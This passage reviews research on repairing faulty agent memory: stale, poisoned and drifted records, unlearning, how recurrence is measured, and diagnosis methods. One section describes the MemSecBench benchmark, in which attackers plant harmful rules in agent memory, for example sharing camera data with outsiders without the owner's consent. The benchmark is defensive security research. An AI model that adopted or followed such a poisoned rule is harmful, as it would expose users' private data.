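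The pattern held for four open-weight models (models anyone can download). None re-derived more than 25% of the changed definition-based values correctly, while exact computation got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, closed most of the gap, reaching 91.8% when it could see every relevant record, although a single re-derivation could take more than 44,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes). Finding a contaminated summary and asking a model to rewrite it may therefore work well for some agents but poorly for others.

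The clearest evidence for provenance links came from deletions. A memory that added records but never invalidated any was right on 9.0% of the values affected by a deletion. For most of these values, the correct answer was that the information no longer existed, but the memory kept returning the old value. When provenance links tied each value to the records the model had cited for it, accuracy rose to 54.7%.

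However, citation links missed 16.9% of the changed values after record revisions and 32.4% after changes of definition. Most of these misses involved records that became relevant only after the agent wrote the value, so the value's provenance didn't include them. For example, if the user meets Dev often enough this month to make him an important contact, the list should change, but it can't link to meetings that hadn't happened when the agent wrote it.

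Xu and colleagues ran six existing memory systems on shorter, three-month histories. After deletions, the systems got between 31.6% and 47.4% of the affected values right. A control that stored nothing derived from the records, and searched the current records each time, got 60.3% right. The gap is approximate because the systems were not all scored on the same values. The version of Mem0 they tested never updates or deletes a memory. Making it drop memories when their source record disappeared raised its accuracy on most kinds of value by 35.9 percentage points.

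These results come from generated histories with precise definitions. Real users rarely define an important contact by a number of meetings, and it is unclear whether exact computation would help much with their vaguer notions.

### Information in fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning needs a different repair because removing records from the store doesn't change the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a version of ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on tool-use data. They compared repairing the store, repairing the weights, and doing both. To repair the weights, they used an unlearning method, which trains a model further so that it stops producing particular material. Forget-set suppression measures how well this worked, and higher values are better.

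| Repair | Stale use | Forget-set suppression | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% | −7.42 |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% | −3.00 |
| Store only | 0% | 12.5% | −5.22 |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% | −1.86 |

Unlearning suppressed most of the outdated material in the model, but 83.4% of later actions still used invalidated information because the summaries and procedures remained in the store. Repairing the store removed those summaries and procedures but hardly changed the model.

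The 0% in the stale-use column covers only outdated information the agent could read from the store. When only the store was repaired, the model's weights still reproduced most of what it was supposed to forget. Unlearning is also incomplete. Full retraining without the withdrawn data reached 91.8% suppression, but took 8.4 times as much computation as the unlearning method. An agent whose memory consists only of text does not have this problem.

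### Medical records with the derived facts removed

The evidence so far suggests that descendants often survive a deletion. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) provides some evidence that removing them solves the problem. Chu used public intensive-care records to test agents that list a patient's medications. In the main test, the agent read the patient's documents and a pharmacy record with another patient's drug on it, then produced a list. The hospital system then revoked the pharmacy record as misfiled, and the agent had to produce the list again.

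Chu compared four set-ups on two small language models. One kept no memory and read the current documents each time. The other three kept extracted facts, with or without summaries, and updated them in different ways. None listed the revoked drug across 288 later uses, 72 without memory and 216 with derived memory.

As Chu points out, this test mainly confirms that the software worked as intended. Every set-up removed the revoked document or the facts derived from it before the next use, so the drug no longer appeared in what the model read. The test also had no comparison in which the derived facts stayed in place after the revocation, so the 288 uses can't show how often the agent would have listed the drug without the removal.

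A second experiment did include that comparison, with a replacement instead of a revocation. For 13 patients, Chu replaced one pharmacy order with a version that doubled the drug's strength. When the old derived facts stayed available, both models gave the outdated strength for 8 of the 13 patients and the new one for none. When the agent discarded the old facts but extracted nothing in their place, it again gave the new strength for none, because the whole line was gone.

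Rebuilding the derived facts helped, but not in every case. The agents then gave the new strength for 8 or 9 of the 13 patients, compared with all 13 when they read the documents afresh. Whenever they missed it, the new value was in the text that the model had been given, and the model left that drug off its list. Most of those drugs had been missing from the list before the change too. Some failures after a repair, then, have nothing to do with leftover errors. (Chu's larger concern is cost, and whether maintaining derived memory is worth it at all.)

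### How much derived memories explain

Results from Wang and colleagues' own benchmark also suggest that descendants of a faulty memory don't cause every error that returns. Across the benchmark's 150 cases, rollback repair checked 143 derived memories possibly affected by a fault. It classified 141 as supported by evidence that did not depend on the fault, and it quarantined none of the 143. Yet 26.6% of the cases it had recovered failed again when rerun from the repaired store. If those 141 memories were sound, contaminated descendants can explain little of that recurrence.

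It is less certain whether the derived memories were sound, because the test for support is lenient. The method traces a derived memory's provenance backwards and accepts a single path to a trusted source, without checking that the source supports everything in the memory. A summary with a correct order status and a wrong refund window could pass because the source supports the order status. A message from the user also counts as a trusted source here, even if it was only a question. Since the agent is instructed to cite the current message when it makes a claim, a memory written during an ordinary exchange may pass almost automatically.

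A variant of the method helps somewhat to decide between these readings. It treated every derived memory as unsupported and lost some sound memories that the full method kept, but recurrence was practically unchanged at 26.5%. If the lenient test had let many contaminated records through, a stricter one should have lowered recurrence. The variant could still have missed some, because it quarantined a memory only if pattern matching found a number, date, identifier or status term from the faulty record in it, so an error expressed in other words would have stayed.

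Leftover derived memories probably caused few of the repeat failures in this benchmark, though the travel case shows that they can cause one. They may cause more in an agent that has been in use for a long time. In 121 of the 150 benchmark cases, the store held no more than 11 sound memories, which leaves little room for summaries of summaries or for procedures learned from runs that an earlier error had already affected.

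## How is recurrence measured, and what does the number leave out?

Under rollback repair, 26.6% of recovered cases failed again when a fresh agent answered the same question a second time. This figure depends on which cases qualify for the second attempt, what the agent is allowed to remember, and which answers count as failures.

### The 150 cases

Wang and colleagues wrote 48 cases about shopping, 49 about travel and 53 about customer support. Each has a multi-turn conversation, a memory store, a set of tools and two execution traces. In the clean trace, the agent works from correct records. To make the faulty trace, the researchers planted one or more faults in the clean store, cut the clean trace back to that point, and ran the agent from there.

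The main fault is a poisoned record in 42 of the 150 cases, a stale record in 34, a wrong-user record in 34 and a drifted summary in 40. Most cases (128) contain one faulty record, and the other 22 contain two or three.

The researchers kept a case only if the fault changed the final answer and had at least one other effect along the way. Every case therefore starts as a failure, so a method that does nothing scores zero. The results also describe only the repair of damaging faults, because the selection excludes faults that don't change the answer.

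Each repair method receives the conversation, the faulty store, the failed trace, the tools and the identifiers of the faulty records. In ordinary use, an agent is not given those identifiers. The clean trace and the expected answer are used only for scoring.

### How the test works

A program checks each final answer against two lists of facts, those the answer must contain and those that would reveal the fault. In the refund-window case, the answer must say that the order has shipped and that the window is 30 days, and it must not say 45 days. An answer that passes counts as a recovery. The recurrence test then has five steps:

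1. Keep only the recovered cases.

2. Start a new agent and clear any state it has.

3. Load the active records from the repaired store, and nothing else.

4. Give the agent the last user message from the original conversation.

5. Check the new answer for required facts and for facts that belong to the fault.

If N₁ is the number of cases that fail this second check and N₀ the number that pass, then

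recurrence = N₁ / (N₁ + N₀).

The researchers exclude any answer that the program can't judge. They probably excluded few or none, because each published rate matches a whole number of cases out of all the recovered cases.

The third step makes the test much harder than asking again in the same chat, where the agent could still use earlier turns and any part of the failed run the repair method kept.

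The fifth step is broader than the word "recurrence" suggests. The paper's main text defines recurrence as the same failure reappearing, but the detailed definition also counts an answer that lacks a required fact. In the refund-window case, the old error, "45 days", would count, but so would "60 days" and "I have no record of the refund window", which don't repeat that error.

### Seven methods on GPT-4o

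The main comparison uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and covers rollback repair and six alternatives:

- No repair leaves the store and the answer as they were.
- Full memory reset deletes every active record and answers the last message again.
- Delete retrieved memories removes the records used in the affected part of the run, then answers again.
- MemAudit-style repair, adapted from a published auditing method, deletes records that contradict others or whose removal improves the answer. It had extra help, because the researchers measured that improvement with the answer check itself.
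- LLM-judge repair asks a language model to plan what to delete and what to redo.
- AgentTrace-style repair picks the step most likely to have caused the wrong answer and reruns the trace from there. It does not clean up the store.
- Rollback repair follows provenance links forward from the faulty records, keeps whatever has independent support, and reruns the affected steps that the answer needs.

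In the table, faulty removal is the share of planted faulty records that the method deliberately took out of use, and benign preservation is the share of sound records that remained. The last column is calculated from the published rates, as explained below.

| Method | Recovery | Recurrence | Faulty removal | Benign preservation | Lasting repair rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.0% | – | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
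| Full memory reset | 40.7% | 19.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Delete retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 19.3% |
| MemAudit-style | 32.0% | 29.2% | 31.1% | 98.0% | 22.7% |
| LLM-judge repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 68.0% |
| AgentTrace-style | 60.7% | 34.1% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 62.7% |

Several of the perfect scores for removing faulty records follow from the design. A full reset deletes everything. Rollback repair always deletes the records identified to it as faulty, and the researchers rejected any LLM-judge plan that didn't delete them. These scores confirm that the methods carried out their instructions.

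Removal rates are also a poor guide to whether the failure will return. About a quarter of the cases recovered by rollback repair failed again, even though it removed every planted record. AgentTrace-style repair scored 0% for removal, but about two-thirds of its recovered cases passed the second check. That 0% is somewhat misleading, because rerunning a step can overwrite a faulty record as a side effect and the metric counts only deliberate removal.

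### Repairs that last

Because the test covers only the cases a method has recovered, each method is tested on a different set. A method that recovers only easy cases may have a low recurrence rate because it was never tested on the difficult ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to consider recurrence together with recovery.

The two rates can be combined into the share of all cases that a method both recovers and keeps correct on the rerun:

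lasting repair rate = recovery × (1 − recurrence).

Rollback repair recovered the immediate answer in 128 of the 150 cases, but 34 of those failed again when the store was used on its own, leaving 94 lasting repairs (62.7%). LLM-judge repair recovered 116, 12 fewer than rollback, but only 14 of those failed again, leaving 102 lasting repairs (68.0%), 8 more than rollback.

A difference of 8 cases in a single run could easily be chance. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 percentage points, slightly more than the difference itself. Both methods were tested on the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison would be more precise, but the paper does not give the data needed for one. On GPT-4o, the two methods seem roughly equal at lasting repair. Rollback repair's higher recovery is therefore not enough reason to choose it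 for lasting repair, although it does need fewer calls to the model.

The broad definition of failure is less of a problem for this combined rate. A missing fact doesn't mean the old error came back, but it should count when measuring whether the agent will answer correctly next week, since an agent that has forgotten the refund window can't give the customer the right answer either.

The researchers never rerun the cases that a method failed to recover. The lasting repair rate counts all of these cases as failures, even though a repair could fix the store and still produce a bad answer on the first attempt.

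### The order changes with the model

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for three of the methods on two other models, Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The counts and lasting repair rates below are again calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Method | Recovered (of 150) | Failed again | Lasting repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rollback repair | 128 | 34 | 62.7% |
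| GPT-4o | LLM-judge repair | 116 | 14 | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | AgentTrace-style | 91 | 31 | 40.0% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Rollback repair | 110 | 10 | 66.7% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | LLM-judge repair | 111 | 12 | 66.0% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | AgentTrace-style | 77 | 12 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Rollback repair | 99 | 6 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | LLM-judge repair | 92 | 18 | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | AgentTrace-style | 73 | 19 | 36.0% |

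On Gemini, rollback repair produces one more lasting repair than LLM-judge repair, which is effectively a tie. On Qwen it produces 19 more, and this is the only one of the three gaps that looks too large to be due to chance.

LLM-judge repair makes 102 lasting repairs on GPT-4o but only 74 on Qwen, while rollback repair hardly varies between models, at 94, 100 and 93. The likely reason is that LLM-judge repair uses the model both to plan the repair and to carry it out. Rollback repair plans with fixed rules, so a weaker model can affect only how well the repair is carried out.

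Recurrence can be misleading by itself. In the same figures, recurrence for rollback repair is 26.6% on GPT-4o and 6.1% on Qwen, but Qwen's agent ended with one fewer lasting repair. It initially recovered 29 fewer cases, and 28 fewer failed again. Perhaps Qwen never recovered many of the cases that GPT-4o recovered and then lost, but checking this would require case-by-case results.

### A store emptied before the rerun

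The most puzzling result in the main table is for full memory reset, which deletes every active record, including the faulty ones, before the agent answers again. Yet 12 of its 61 recovered cases failed on the rerun, a recurrence rate of 19.7%.

The 61 recoveries are easier to explain, because an agent with an empty store can still draw on the earlier conversation, call a tool, or find what it needs in the user's message. It can also save new records while answering, and the rerun agent receives only those records.

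A likely explanation for the other 12 failures is that the agent took the answer from the conversation and did not save it. The rerun removed the conversation, so the new agent had nowhere to find the fact. The first agent could instead have copied the old error from an earlier turn into a new record, but this is less likely because it had just answered the question correctly.

This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many recurrences contained the old error and how many merely lacked a required fact. It fits the result from Peng and colleagues, whose coding agent got far fewer tasks right after one correct record was removed, even though no false record replaced it.

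If the inference is right, lost information also causes an unknown share of the recurrence under other methods, including some of rollback repair's 34 cases. A more thorough search for copies of the error would not prevent these recurrences, because it would not restore the lost facts.

In the drug-strength experiment, Chu kept these outcomes apart by counting separately whether the agent gave the new strength, gave the old one or left the drug out, and whether it kept the patient's other medications. A single failure rate would have made keeping the outdated facts look no worse than discarding them, since neither produced the new strength for any patient. Chu also included in the denominator runs that crashed or broke off, so failing early could not improve a set-up's results.

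### The same question, in the same words

The rerun uses the user's last message word for word. Retrieval depends on wording, so a paraphrase might return different records, including a leftover copy of the error that the original wording did not retrieve.

The rerun also comes right after the repair, with no new conversations or merged records in between, so it can't detect a corrected record that later reverts. Choi and colleagues call this recurrence.

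The recurrence rate also doesn't show whether the repaired record is safe to use for a different request. Zhang and Lin (2026) tested this in *After the Fix* on 200 pairs of related tasks. In each pair, an agent failed the first task, then used feedback to revise its work until the result was accepted. Zhang and Lin then gave the second task to an agent that had the record of the failed attempt, that record plus the accepted repair, or no record.

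Half of the pairs came from ThinkingBox, a set of insurance and consulting workflows. The other half came from APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting. Zhang and Lin ran the APEX pairs with and without the files left over from the first task. The table shows the share of second tasks that succeeded when the record was the full history of the first task.

| Record available | ThinkingBox | APEX, with earlier files | APEX, text only |
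|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Failed attempt | 23% | 42% | 45% |
| Failed attempt and accepted repair | 67% | 41% | 45% |

In ThinkingBox, the agent did much better with the repaired record than with the failed one, and also better than with no record. In APEX, repair made no clear difference, and the agent did about as well without any record.

The average for APEX with text only did not change because ten second tasks went from failure to success with the repaired record and ten others went from success to failure. One of the tasks that became failures required a valuation that discounted cash flows from the middle of each year. One condensed form of the repaired record described a different convention as approved by the user. The agent calculated the answer both ways and chose the convention in the record. It had got the task right with no record and with every version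 of the unrepaired record.

A correction stored in memory can be valid for one task and wrong for the next. Suppose a repair writes "refund window: 30 days" to memory for a case involving home goods, and the customer later asks about headphones, which have a different window. The agent might pass the recurrence test and then give a wrong answer that the repair made possible.

Zhang and Lin supplied the records directly, so they did not test whether an agent would retrieve them. The benefit in ThinkingBox is also less certain than it would be with 100 independent pairs, because the tasks fall into only 15 related groups.

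### Fifty cases with several faults

For a harder test, Wang and colleagues adapted 50 cases, including the ServiceNow button label, from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark built from long logs of agents at work. Of these cases, 45 contain two to four faulty records, which often repeat the same mistake at different levels of detail. However, the faults are still planted, and all are poisoned records.

The counts below are calculations from the published percentages, for GPT-4o.

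| Method | Recovered (of 50) | Failed again | Lasting repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory reset | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Delete retrieved memories | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| MemAudit-style | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| LLM-judge repair | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| AgentTrace-style | 27 | 1 | 26 |
| Rollback repair | 34 | 2 | 32 |

Full memory reset has the lowest recurrence of all, 0%, and recovered three cases. Ranking these methods by recurrence alone would put it first.

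Rollback repair has the highest rate of lasting repairs, at 64%, compared with 52% for AgentTrace-style repair and 24% for LLM-judge repair. Its recurrence rate is 5.9%, far below the 26.6% in the main benchmark. The choice of faults probably explains at least part of that difference, since none of the poisoned cases that rollback repair recovered in the main benchmark failed again.

Recovery with LLM-judge repair fell from 77.3% to 26.0%, perhaps because the model had trouble following the required plan format. Every valid plan had to delete all the named faulty records, but the method removed only 61.3% of them here. The model therefore seems to have produced no valid plan in many cases, which the researchers marked as failed. A model that followed the format more reliably might recover much more often without being any better at diagnosis.

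The 50 cases were also selected in a way that favours repair. Wang and colleagues kept only cases whose correct answer they could recover and verify from the text, which excluded ambiguous questions and anything that depended on what a screen looked like. Rollback repair's recovery fell from 85.3% to 68.0%, and they take this as evidence that the main results are an upper bound on what to expect in real use.

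Both sets of results come from single runs, with the models set to vary their output as little as possible. None of the three models is a current frontier model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two are small or built for speed. The ranking changed between these three, so it could change again with a stronger model.

### Checking the store instead of the answer

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) evaluates repair by inspecting what is left in memory. In each of its 310 cases, an attacker tries to get a harmful rule into an agent's memory. Under one such rule, a smart-home assistant would share device status and camera information with an after-sales group without asking the owner again.

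Each case has three stages. In the Write stage, the agent encounters the rule during an ordinary task and may save it. If it does, the researchers make two copies of the poisoned memory store. One copy goes to the Execute stage, where the agent gets a harmless task and may retrieve the rule, follow it and cause harm. The other goes to the Forget stage, where the agent gets a general prompt to check its memory for unsafe content, correct what it can confirm, and leave the rest alone.

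A repair succeeds only if the harmful rule no longer operates and every required benign memory remains in some form. A model judges both conditions from the stored records. Clearing the store would delete the required memories along with the harmful rule, so a full reset would count as a failure in every case here, even though it kept 49 of its 61 recoveries under Wang and colleagues' test.

The researchers ran all the cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, the harmful rule was stored in 84.2% of cases. When it was, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time, but they did so while keeping the benign memories only 56.1% of the time. Repairs therefore failed more often because benign memories were lost than because the harmful rule remained in effect.

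This design avoids two weaknesses of the recurrence test. The agent writes the faulty record itself during a task, and nobody tells it which record is at fault. But Execute and Forget start from separate copies, so the harmful task never runs on the repaired store. Retrieval may also no longer find a benign memory that survives in the records, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 56.1% is therefore neither a recovery rate nor the complement of a recurrence rate, and can't be compared with the lasting repair rates above.

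Results for one agent may not carry over to another. With the memory system A-MEM and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, repair succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases when the agent ran on software called OpenClaw, but in 24.0% when it ran on an alternative called Hermes. Wang and colleagues changed the model but used a single agent design.

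## Which errors return most often after repair?

Stale records account for most of the errors that return under rollback repair. Wang and colleagues broke down their GPT-4o results by the main fault in each case. The counts and the last column below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Fault | Cases | Recovered | Failed again | Lasting repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 42 | 34 (81.0%) | 0 (0%) | 81.0% |
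| Stale | 34 | 32 (94.1%) | 25 (78.1%) | 20.6% |
| Wrong-user | 34 | 24 (70.6%) | 3 (12.5%) | 61.8% |
| Summary drift | 40 | 38 (95.0%) | 6 (15.8%) | 80.0% |

Stale cases make up less than a quarter of the benchmark but account for 25 of its 34 recurrences. Among the other recovered cases, 9 of 96 (9.4%) failed again, compared with 26.6% of recovered cases across the whole benchmark. Only 7 of the 34 stale cases stayed repaired, even though stale faults rank among the easiest to repair when judged only by corrected answers.

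The difference between stale faults and the rest is much too large to be due to chance. The 0% for poisoned records is less certain because it is based on 34 cases. If the true rate were 8%, a sample of that size would still have no failures about 6% of the time.

This breakdown covers one repair method on one model. Rollback repair had only 10 recurrences in total with Gemini-3.6-Flash and 6 with Qwen3.6-27B, so stale records can't have caused 25 recurrences with either model.

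### What a stale fault removes from the store

The way the researchers build a stale fault suggests why it returns so often. They start from a clean run in which the agent correctly updated, merged or deleted an old record, and then make that step fail:

1. They reactivate the old record.

2. They remove the new record that the step produced, along with any memories derived from it.

3. They leave the step in the log but edit it so that it produces nothing and refers to the old record.

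In the travel example, this restores the preference for economy flights and removes the one for business class. The store now has no record of what the user wants. That information may survive only in the message where the user announced the switch.

Rollback repair deletes the economy record, so the store holds neither preference. As after a full memory reset, the agent can still answer correctly from the conversation, but the new agent in the recurrence test can't. That new agent might choose economy because it is the usual default, and repeat the old error even though the economy record is gone.

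This explanation is an inference. Wang and colleagues report only that "stale state suppression remains fragile", which suggests that the old value resurfaces. That could also happen, because the edited step in the log still refers to the old record, and an agent that reruns the step might save the old preference again. But the repair always deletes the old record itself, and a missing replacement would explain why stale faults have both high recovery and high recurrence. It would also match Peng and colleagues' finding that removing a corrupted record restored few of the lost tasks.

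The repair can restore the missing record by rerunning the failed update and saving the result. Wang and colleagues' method keeps a failed update eligible for a rerun, but the rerun may not produce a new record. The method gives the model the old step only as an untrusted hint and changes memory only if the repaired evidence still justifies the change. The researchers do not report how often the method reran a failed update or how often this restored the missing record.

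If this explanation is right, stale faults caused by a failed deletion should rarely recur. In these cases the old record should have been removed and not replaced, so deleting it is a complete repair. Dividing the 34 stale cases into failed updates, failed merges and failed deletions would test this, but the published results don't include that breakdown.

### Where the correct value can still be found

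A poisoned fact may be easy to replace because its source is still available. In one shopping case, the user asks for the best current price on a product that the agent remembers. StoreC sells it for $63.99, but a poisoned record puts StoreC's price at $88.67, so the agent recommends StoreB at $66.95. Rollback repair deletes the poisoned record and calls the price-comparison tool again, which returns the correct price, and the agent saves it. Even if the agent had saved nothing, a new agent with the same tool could have looked up the price.

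No tool can look up a user's preference, such as whether they prefer black or red running shoes. But when a saved preference is poisoned, the log still contains the step that saved it, and rollback repair reruns that step to write a corrected record. Wang and colleagues require this rerun for any step that produced a faulty record, even if the step's inputs were sound.

The same rule helps with summary drift. In the refund-window case, the repair reran the update that had produced the 45-day summary and saved a new summary with the correct 30 days. Deletion alone would have left a gap, as it does with the stale preference. But the drifted summary came from a faulty step that the repair must rerun, whereas the step that first saved the economy preference was correct at the time.

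A wrong-user record usually needs no replacement because the researchers add it to a store that already holds the user's own records. Removing it mostly restores the earlier state. This fits the low recurrence, but not the low recovery of 70.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that another person's record can look like a coherent part of the user's history. That would make the record hard to detect, but the benchmark identifies the faulty record for every repair method.

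### Domain and store size

Of the three domains, errors return most often in shopping, where 14 of 35 recovered cases failed again (40.0%). The rate is 24.0% for customer support (12 of 50) and 18.6% for travel (8 of 43). Shopping also has the lowest recovery rate, so only 44% of its cases end in a lasting repair, compared with 72% for customer support and 71% for travel.

Stale faults can't account for all 14 recurrences in shopping. The domain has only 10 stale cases, the fewest of any, so at least 4 recurrences must come from wrong-user records or drifted summaries. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to fine distinctions between products, sellers, prices and stock levels, where a small error can change which item the agent selects.

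Recurrence also varies with the number of sound active records in the store, but not in a consistent direction:

| Sound active records | Cases | Recovered | Failed again | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 27 | 24 | 14 | 58.3% |
| 6–8 | 36 | 28 | 2 | 7.1% |
| 9–11 | 58 | 53 | 17 | 32.1% |
| 12 or more | 29 | 23 | 1 | 4.3% |

Wang and colleagues warn that these groups differ in size and in their mix of faults, and the mix probably matters a great deal. The two groups with low recurrence contain only 3 repeat failures in total, so at least 22 of the 25 stale recurrences must fall in the other two. Building a stale fault also removes sound records, which may push some of these cases into the smallest group. Small stores might themselves be riskier, since they are less likely to hold a second copy of a lost fact, but that effect can't be separated from the effect of stale faults using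 this table.

### When the old and new records are both present

An error can return even after the correction is saved if the old record stays active. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested this with real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. The old and new statements both name Sagan, so similarity search has little basis for preferring the current one. It ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of 468 such questions.

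Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions. But the old version usually remained further down the list, where the model could still read it. To measure the harm, Murshed compared two memory policies that returned the same first result for every question. One kept only the latest version of each fact and the other kept all versions. When the models saw no dates, keeping the old versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other.

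A model can answer with an outdated fact even when it has been told how to tell which fact is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer repeated the outdated value.

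The true effect of age may be smaller than measured, because the "current" facts in this test were invented and the outdated ones often matched the real world. For example, one statement correctly credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and a later one credited it to Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training rather than on the older statement.

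Deleting the old version avoids this competition but loses history. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the agent should stop using the Sydney record for restaurant suggestions, but it still needs the record to answer questions about where the user used to live. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *PACMI* that keeps such records, labels them as superseded and ranks them lower for questions about the present. It gave 3 wrong answers to 300 questions, though the benchmark made the task easier by supplying the links between records and always including the new evidence.

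### Agents that retrieve the new evidence and act on the old

Often, nobody states that an old record has expired. The STALE benchmark tests whether agents can infer it. Chao and colleagues distinguish direct changes, such as a new flat in another city that shows the user has moved, from indirect ones, such as the cyclist's broken leg, which rules out commuting by bike. They ask three kinds of question about each scenario.

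| Question | Gemini-3.1-pro, direct change | Gemini-3.1-pro, indirect change | LightMem errors despite retrieving the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92.0% correct | 69.0% correct | 56.1% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30.0% correct | 14.0% correct | 99.0% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71.0% correct | 55.0% correct | 78.6% |

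Gemini-3.1-pro, the best model in the original study, usually recognised an outdated state when asked about it directly. It did much worse when the question assumed the old state was still current. This could matter after a repair, because a user who has heard the wrong answer may repeat it. A customer who was told "45 days" might begin the next session with "Since I have 45 days to return this...". Wang and colleagues' recurrence test repeats the original question, so it doesn't cover later questions that assume the wrong answer.

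The last column shows that retrieval is only part of the problem. LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question and 67.8% of the third, but most of its answers were still wrong. Part of the failure began when it stored the evidence. The three existing entries it selected for comparison included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of these outdated entries as needing an update.

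STALE involves no repair, so these figures measure how often agents rely on outdated information, not how often a corrected error returns. But they suggest that a repair that only adds the new fact is unlikely to last.

Chao and colleagues' system, CUPMem, decides what to do with old records as soon as new evidence arrives. It can keep, retire or replace a record, or mark the matter as unresolved so that the agent doesn't fall back on the old value. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was smaller for questions like the commute request, where it scored 32.0% after direct changes and 43.0% after indirect ones. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) reports a lower overall score for CUPMem in a separate comparison, 51.7%, which is still far above Mem0's 6.2%.

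*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted STALE's indirect changes to a team of agents, in which one agent leaves, the others change the shared plans, and the first agent returns. Restoring everything the returning agent had known gave overall scores of 6% to 8% across three models, while starting it with an empty memory gave 9% to 16%. The paper's method, also called TRACE, checks each old record against what changed during the absence. It scored 88.8% with Gemini-3-flash but only 52.3% and 54.4% with models from Qwen and DeepSeek. In a smaller comparison on Qwen, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, although CUPMem used about four times as many tokens.

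Open-ended requests are hard partly because an answer can depend on an old fact without mentioning it. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) describe a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas. The suggestions may suit Seattle without naming it. When a model checked draft answers for outdated assumptions, it caught 44% to 100% of those made visible by the question or answer, but only 6% to 38% of those in open-ended answers.

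Sun and He therefore start from the changed facts and check whether the draft fits each new value. This method scored 73.6% on the full STALE benchmark, up from 68.6% with their previous method. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls reached 69.2%, so extra computation explains little of the gain. The new method brought no improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

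## How can the memory that caused an error be found?

Rollback repair can start only after the faulty records are identified, and Wang and colleagues leave that to a separate detector. But in ordinary use, an agent gets at most a complaint that its answer was wrong. Any faulty record the detector misses stays in the store. Rollback repair accepts any active record as evidence unless it has been diagnosed as faulty or affected, so a missed record can also cause the repair to keep claims it would otherwise discard.

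Faulty records are hard to find because they look like any other evidence. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent whose memory labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When a user asks which photos show frangipani, the agent retrieves that record, cites it and returns the wallflower photo.

Jiang and colleagues first told a model that its answer was wrong, showed it the full record of how the memory was built and used, and asked it once which stage was at fault. Across 215 failures, the model named the answering step in 74% of its first diagnoses. Excluding yes/no questions, repairs based on this method recovered 32% of the failures, while answering again with step-by-step analysis recovered 31%. An early version that checked one stage at a time recovered 60%.

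### Checking backward from the answer

That version became MemDoctor. The model that built the memory also does the diagnosis, without seeing the correct answer. It lists up to four facts that the question requires and looks for them in this order:

1. Answer. If the retrieved records state every fact but the facts lead to a different answer, the agent misread them. It answers again from those facts.

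2. Retrieval. If a fact is missing, the model searches records that ranked too low for the agent to see, down to rank 50. If it finds the fact there, it passes that record to the answering step.

3. Update. If the fact is still missing, the model looks through earlier versions of the records. If a later merge lost the fact, the model rebuilds the record from its versions and the original conversation.

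4. Writing. If no version states the fact correctly, the fault lies in how the agent first wrote the record. The model rewrites it from the original conversation.

A diagnosis has to cite content that the program can find in a record, an earlier version or a stored image. This requirement stops the model from inventing evidence, and it can also overrule the model's verdict. In the warehouse example, the model approved the answer "a significant amount" because it matched the altered record. A separate check found that the record didn't include the exact amount, so MemDoctor rewrote the record and recovered the missing percentage.

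The rule offers little protection against a specific wrong value. In the refund-window case, answering the question requires the current refund window, the retrieved summary gives 45 days, and the agent answers 45 days. MemDoctor would probably find nothing wrong and stop at the first step, without checking the older summary, which gives 30 days.

### How often the backward check succeeds

Jiang and colleagues tested MemDoctor on 247 wrong answers caused by planted errors. The model received no feedback in the first round. In up to four more rounds, it was told only that its previous answers had been wrong. In 67% of cases it identified the stage where the error began, and in 62% it reached the correct answer.

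The 67% is a generous measure of diagnosis, because a case counts if the model names the right stage in any round. With four stages and up to five rounds, a model could do fairly well by naming a different stage each time. Feedback also contributed much of the recovery. Of the 247 cases, 180 went on to a second round, so the model must have fixed the other 67 (27%) without being told that anything was wrong.

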